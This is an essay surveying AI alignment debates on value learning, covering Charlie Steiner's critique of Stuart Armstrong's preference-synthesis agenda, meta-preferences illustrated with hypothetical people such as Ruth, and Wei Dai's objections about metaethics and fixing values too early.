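The researcher Charlie Steiner is less willing to trust people's views about their own thinking. Steiner's sympathetic response to Armstrong's agenda, *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9*, warns that people often say things about how to reason that would be disastrous if a machine acted on them. For example, Ruth might agree, when asked, that a clear principle should always beat a mere feeling. That sounds sensible, but applying it would override her love for her mother in favour of a rule about treating everyone equally.

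Steiner thinks Armstrong's procedure has to rely on such remarks because it collects preferences through a great many short questions and treats each answer separately, as if a person with no memory had answered them all. Nothing makes the answers consistent with one another, so the procedure uses the person's principles for combining them. This would work well if people were reliable about those principles, but Steiner guesses that they aren't, and that a better method would have the machine build one model of the whole person, which could provide the consistency.

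Armstrong's agenda partly protects against this, since a weak meta-preference won't always override a strong preference. But a philosopher might hold a theory about reasoning strongly enough for it to override even strong preferences.

In the discussion that followed, a commenter argued that well-chosen questions could be enough. The machine would find every reasonable way of extending a person's values, invent cases on which those ways disagree, and ask the person about them until few possibilities were left. Steiner replied that people give contradictory answers about unfamiliar cases, and sometimes say foolish things to protect their self-image. Asking more questions helps when the answers are noisy, but much less when the same flattering self-image shapes every answer.

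In a series of essays, Steiner later gave up the idea that people have a fixed set of true preferences. If they did, it would be almost impossible for a machine to learn them exactly, and a powerful machine that got them slightly wrong would do great damage. *Goodhart*, one of these essays, argues that people are physical systems, and that inferring their preferences always means choosing a model of them. (The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops working well once people aim at it.) Two observers can agree about everything a reluctant addict has ever done and still disagree about whether he wants heroin. Steiner proposes that a machine should choose between such models by learning how people want to be modelled.

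In the short talk *Meta-Preferences Are Weird*, Steiner describes three things we might mean by saying that a smoker wants to quit. The smoker might take a pill that removed the habit. They might feel and talk in certain ways about giving up. Or, if someone were training a very capable machine on their behaviour, they might try to change its code so that it didn't count smoking among their real preferences. A person could do any one of these without the others. Ruth might turn down a pill that stopped her gossiping, because her evenings would be dull without it, and still not want a machine to describe her as someone who values gossip.

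The talk also covers where following one's meta-preferences might lead. Each change to Ruth's preferences may change what she then wants to become. Steiner compares this to water running downhill. It may stop in a nearby lake, which represents a somewhat more consistent Ruth, or run on to the ocean, where people who started out very different all end up alike and little of the original person is left. A sudden change, such as a religious conversion, makes this harder to judge. One listener suggested that a distant state might be acceptable if a person could reach it in a single jump. Steiner wasn't persuaded, because the distance was what worried him.

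Steiner prefers to treat higher-level preferences as corrections to the lower ones, each smaller than the last, so that the process stays close to its starting point. If the first correction moves Ruth's weight for gossip by 10, the second by 3 and the third by 1, the weight soon stops changing. The alternative treats each level as the source of the level below and looks for a set of preferences that satisfies its own meta-preferences. A small change near the top can then alter every level below it.

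A machine needs some model of Ruth before it can interpret what she says about how to model her. If its first model treats her complaints about gossip as expressing her real values, she will seem to want a model that respects the complaints; if it treats them as habit, she will seem to want one that ignores them. Steiner wants machines to stay sensitive to several interpretations of a person's values, and to avoid making the world extremely good by one interpretation at the expense of the others. This is a sound precaution for Ruth, where the interpretations differ by a few hours of television. It doesn't help if Martin, when asked, says he wants the machine to regard his dancing as a sickness.

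### Fixing values too early

Wei Dai's larger objection is that nobody yet knows enough philosophy to choose any of these methods. In discussion with Armstrong, Dai pointed out that building values out of people's existing preferences takes a position in *metaethics*, the study of what moral claims mean and what could make them true. It assumes that no moral truth exists independently of what people want. If that assumption is wrong and, for example, only the total amount of happiness matters, a future built from everyone's preferences would devote only a small share of the universe's resources to increasing happiness. Dai would count that as a terrible outcome, and preferred not to commit to a plan that ruled out an independent moral truth.

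Dai also thought that many people's meta-preferences seem terrible. Even the reasonable ones differ and would lead different people to different values, which can't all be right if there is a moral truth. Dai would worry less if the method started from someone like the philosopher William MacAskill. But MacAskill wants to work out his values by doing philosophy, so a machine that followed this preference would have to learn to do philosophy well, and nobody can explain how people do that.

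Armstrong answered each of these points. He found moral realism, the view that there are moral truths, less coherent the more he worked on it, and asked realists to define their terms and start proving their claims. If they produced strong evidence, designers could build it in, or could tell people about it and let their preferences respond. Where someone's meta-preferences were terrible, he would give more weight to their ordinary preferences. A machine could in theory simulate MacAskill until he was satisfied with his method. Armstrong expected his own scheme to produce something more modest. MacAskill would see why someone had built it, but would find it not quite coherent.

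The reply about terrible meta-preferences would help Martin and the man who is ashamed of his pity. But someone has to decide which meta-preferences are terrible, and, as Dai said, it can't be the person who holds them. If there are moral truths, designers will need to override people's own ideas about how to reason, which Dai called "metaphilosophical paternalism", and Armstrong's scheme doesn't allow for this.

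Another participant questioned whether waiting would help, since people must at some point hand control to a procedure they chose in advance. It wasn't obvious to them why Armstrong's procedure was much worse than whatever careful philosophers would eventually pick. Dai had a small hope that a good account of how to do philosophy, once found, would look clearly right to most people who understood the subject, as the methods of mathematics and science do now. Otherwise, Dai thought the world would have to coordinate so that competition to build powerful AI didn't force anyone to lock in values early.

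Armstrong argues for holding people's values fixed because they will become fixed anyway once people can alter their own minds. He admits that this is hard on anyone who thinks moral growth is part of who they are. His scheme still allows some growth, since a person who wants to support whatever political system lets people flourish can change sides when the evidence changes. Allowing more than that is difficult. He considered a function that makes someone gradually less selfish, but said it felt like cheating because everyone would already know where that person would end up.

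A commenter raised a similar worry with Ku, that people's moral views depend heavily on the competition for status around them, and that people can sometimes gain status by refusing ever to reconsider. Ku regarded such pressures as biases that the method would filter out, and thought they were a greater danger for schemes that simulate a whole person, faults included. Ku is right if the pressure only interferes with someone's reasoning. But if the person has adopted "never reconsider" as a standard, Ku's definition of distortion would not cover it.

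Some people hope that AI will make these problems easier. In a comment on the essay *Reminder*, Dai named metaethics and the study of how to do philosophy as the central philosophical problems in AI alignment. Dai warned against assuming that the unsolved philosophy is mostly technical, like decision theory, where researchers can see roughly what a solution would look like and might expect machines to fill in the details.

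*Is metaethics unnecessary given intent aligned AI* takes up the question in response to Dai. An intent-aligned AI tries to do what its users want, so perhaps they could ask it to work out the metaethics. The essay describes the usual argument against relying on this, which is that a machine able to pursue any goal still needs someone to specify the goal. Even if everyone got a vote, people would ask for different things depending on how the question was worded, and somebody would have to decide who counts as a person and how to add up the votes.

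The same difficulty arises with one person. Ruth could tell an obedient machine to work out whether she should stop enjoying gossip. It would have to decide whether to go by her calm judgements, her averaged weights, her own standards of reasoning or the way she wants to be described. If it asked her to choose, she would probably want to know what answer each method would lead to.
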